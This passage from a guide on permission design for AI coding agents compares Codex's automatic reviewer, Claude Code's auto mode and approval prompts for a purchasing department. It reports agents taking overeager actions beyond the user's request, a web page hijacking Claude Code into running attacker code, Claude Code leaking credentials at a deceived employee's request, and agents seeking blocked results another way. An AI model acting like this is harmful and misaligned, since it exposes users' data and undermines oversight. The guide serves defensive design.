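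People did much better in Yan's experiment, where those who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They saw at most 18 prompts, the prompts described each action in plain language, and supervising the agent was their only job. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions helped most.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true decline may well be larger.

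### Codex's automatic review

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a separate Codex agent decides. This reviewer receives requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as:

- running a command outside the sandbox
- connecting to a blocked host
- editing a file outside the writable folders
- calling an MCP tool that needs approval
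- opening a new website in the browser

The reviewer doesn't see actions that the rules already allow. OpenAI's list doesn't include queries from Codex's own search tool, so Codex could probably send a search containing Northgate's price without review.

For each request, the reviewer reads a condensed record of the session, including tool results, and the exact action. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks. It then assesses the risk and how clearly the user authorised the action:

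| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the policy allows it |
| High | The action needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and no rule may forbid it |
| Critical | The reviewer refuses |

When the reviewer rates an image upload as high-risk, it may approve the upload if the buyer asked for it, but it should refuse if the agent initiated it.

Codex also refuses the action if the review fails, for example because the reviewer's answer is unreadable. If the review times out, the action doesn't run either, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Blocking the action in both cases follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle.

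After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result another way. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, which stops an agent from repeating its request until the reviewer makes a mistake.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without any review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people had to answer three questions instead of 720.

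On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. OpenAI's own testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't present it as a security guarantee.

### Claude Code's auto mode

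Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode reviews more than requests to leave a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode also reviews shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools, but not file reads or edits to the project. Anthropic doesn't say whether it reviews web searches, so the department should test this before relying on auto mode to catch a search query that contains a bid.

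The review has two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage lowered the false alarms to 0.4%, but it let more overeager actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions, which is the source of Anthropic's 83% catch rate. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%.

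The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A misled agent therefore can't argue for its action, and text on a hostile page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't check facts that appear only in the results.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a buyer's request to "find a replacement for this pump" isn't clear permission to upload a photograph of the factory.

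After a denial, Claude usually tries a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule.

Anthropic's newer results are better than 83%, although they come from different tests. Besides the 89% in the tester study, a version of auto mode that Anthropic had strengthened caught 93% of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

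Auto mode was also the second model in the July 2026 test in which all 720 prompt injections failed. In September, however, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode. According to the researcher, Anthropic replied that this was working as designed because auto mode is a convenience feature, not a security guarantee. Commands should therefore stay in a sandbox with restricted network access even when a reviewer model checks them.

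### Limits that the user never stated

Reviewer models do much worse when they have to guess what the user would permit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave agents vague requests, such as to delete old files from a project. The correct answer allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. They then showed the reviewers the same actions again, with the limit added to the request:

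| Product | Forbidden actions blocked, vague request | Forbidden actions blocked, limit stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 74–80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

The benchmark leaves out limits on purpose, so the low figures don't measure performance in ordinary use. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or any tool result, so a human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. Switching to a stronger reviewer model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

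Stating the limit also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the limits stated in full, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. These limits came from the answer key, whereas a real user may forget one.

In one run, Codex's reviewer judged 30 medium-risk actions to be poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. These mistakes suggest that the reviewer should refuse any action that breaks a limit the user has stated, whatever the estimated damage. For the pump comparison, the buyer could write "upload only pictures from the cropped folder, and only to the approved image service", and an ordinary program could enforce both conditions.

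### A request from a deceived user

A clear request helps only if it reflects what the user really wants. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The harmful request came from a deceived employee and looked like routine work. All 25 runs used the same request, so the result measures how often Claude complied, but not how easily employees can be deceived.

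An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee, who already believed the task was legitimate. A reviewer model that checks for the user's authorisation would have found it in the request. So the user's consent can't be the only check, whether the user gives it in a prompt or a model infers it from the request.

Anthropic now has a category of actions that auto mode is never supposed to approve, even if the user asks. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside party, and organisations can add their own rules. But users can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves, and an attacker could persuade them to do so. A deceived user can't make an exception to a network block that only an administrator can change.

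### Expert approval or a fixed boundary

Anthropic justifies approval prompts in Claude Code by pointing to the expertise of the tool's users, who are mostly developers. When a decision needs expertise that typical users lack, as with the office workers who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic recommends that administrators set an absolute, always-on boundary.

Professional testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, which weakens the case for expert approval. Sometimes expertise can't help because the approval prompt leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where the user sees the command but not the code in the script. Experts are more useful for reviewing finished work and writing rules in advance, when they have time to investigate.

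Fixed boundaries also block legitimate work, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn to full-access mode or write very broad rules. A boundary works only if users can't bypass it in these ways, and they need a reasonably quick way to get it changed. A buyer who needs rates from another bank could ask an administrator, who would check the site and add it for the whole department. This takes longer than clicking "allow", but the administrator isn't in the middle of the buyer's task.

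Yan's experiment also shows why some requests should be refused without asking the user. In the group with a reviewer model, the model correctly sent participants all seven actions that exceeded the task, and participants approved 46% of them.

The purchasing department could divide the decisions as follows:

| Request | Who decides | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search with text from a bid | Nobody; a fixed rule refuses | No approval is possible |
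| Connect the comparer to any host | Nobody; a fixed rule refuses | No approval is possible |
| Let the collector's scripts connect to a new public site | An administrator | Until the next review of the list |
| Upload a cropped photograph | The buyer | One upload |
| Let the collector save files in another folder that holds no private data | A reviewer model | One action |

The buyer decides only about the photograph, because the buyer would probably recognise a confidential part of the factory in the background and a model might not.

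### What a prompt should tell the user

Many approval prompts show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. The YoloFS paper found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 misuse reports it studied. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts didn't give enough information for a sensible decision.

A prompt about the web should say what will leave, who will receive it and what else the approval permits:

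| | Search | New domain | Image upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could leave | The exact query, with any words from private files highlighted | Any file that the connecting program can read | The exact picture after cropping, with a note of any metadata |
| Who receives it | The named search company | The site's owner, and anyone with an account there if the site accepts uploads | The named image service |
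| What approval permits | One query | Sending data to the site as well as reading it | One upload |
| Whether it is reversible | No | The user can close the connection but can't recover the data | No, unless the service deletes its copy |
| Safer alternative | Search for the pump's name only | Use rates that the agent has already saved | Search with a written description |

A permission request should put the most important fact first. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they skim requests, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. "Send this photograph to an image search company?" is therefore a better title than "Allow image_search?". Yan's prompts similarly named the data, the recipient or the amount of money in plain language, hid technical names behind an icon, and didn't recommend an answer.

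The label "read-only" needs particular care. In the same survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, so the label could reassure a buyer who is about to disclose a bid in a web search.

The harness should fill in these facts from the tool call. If the agent wrote the prompt, a misled agent could describe a harmful upload as routine. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer model for this reason, and people can be persuaded too. The prompt can still include the agent's reason for the request, as long as it labels that reason as the agent's statement.

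Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. For the photograph, the buttons could be "Don't send this picture" and "Don't search with pictures". Without the second option, the agent might crop the picture differently and ask again.

They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired. If a buyer approves ten uploads in a row, the harness shouldn't offer to approve the eleventh automatically. The department could instead plant an occasional fake request that staff ought to refuse, such as one to upload an uncropped photograph, and make sure it never runs. The share of these requests that buyers refuse would show whether they are reading the prompts.
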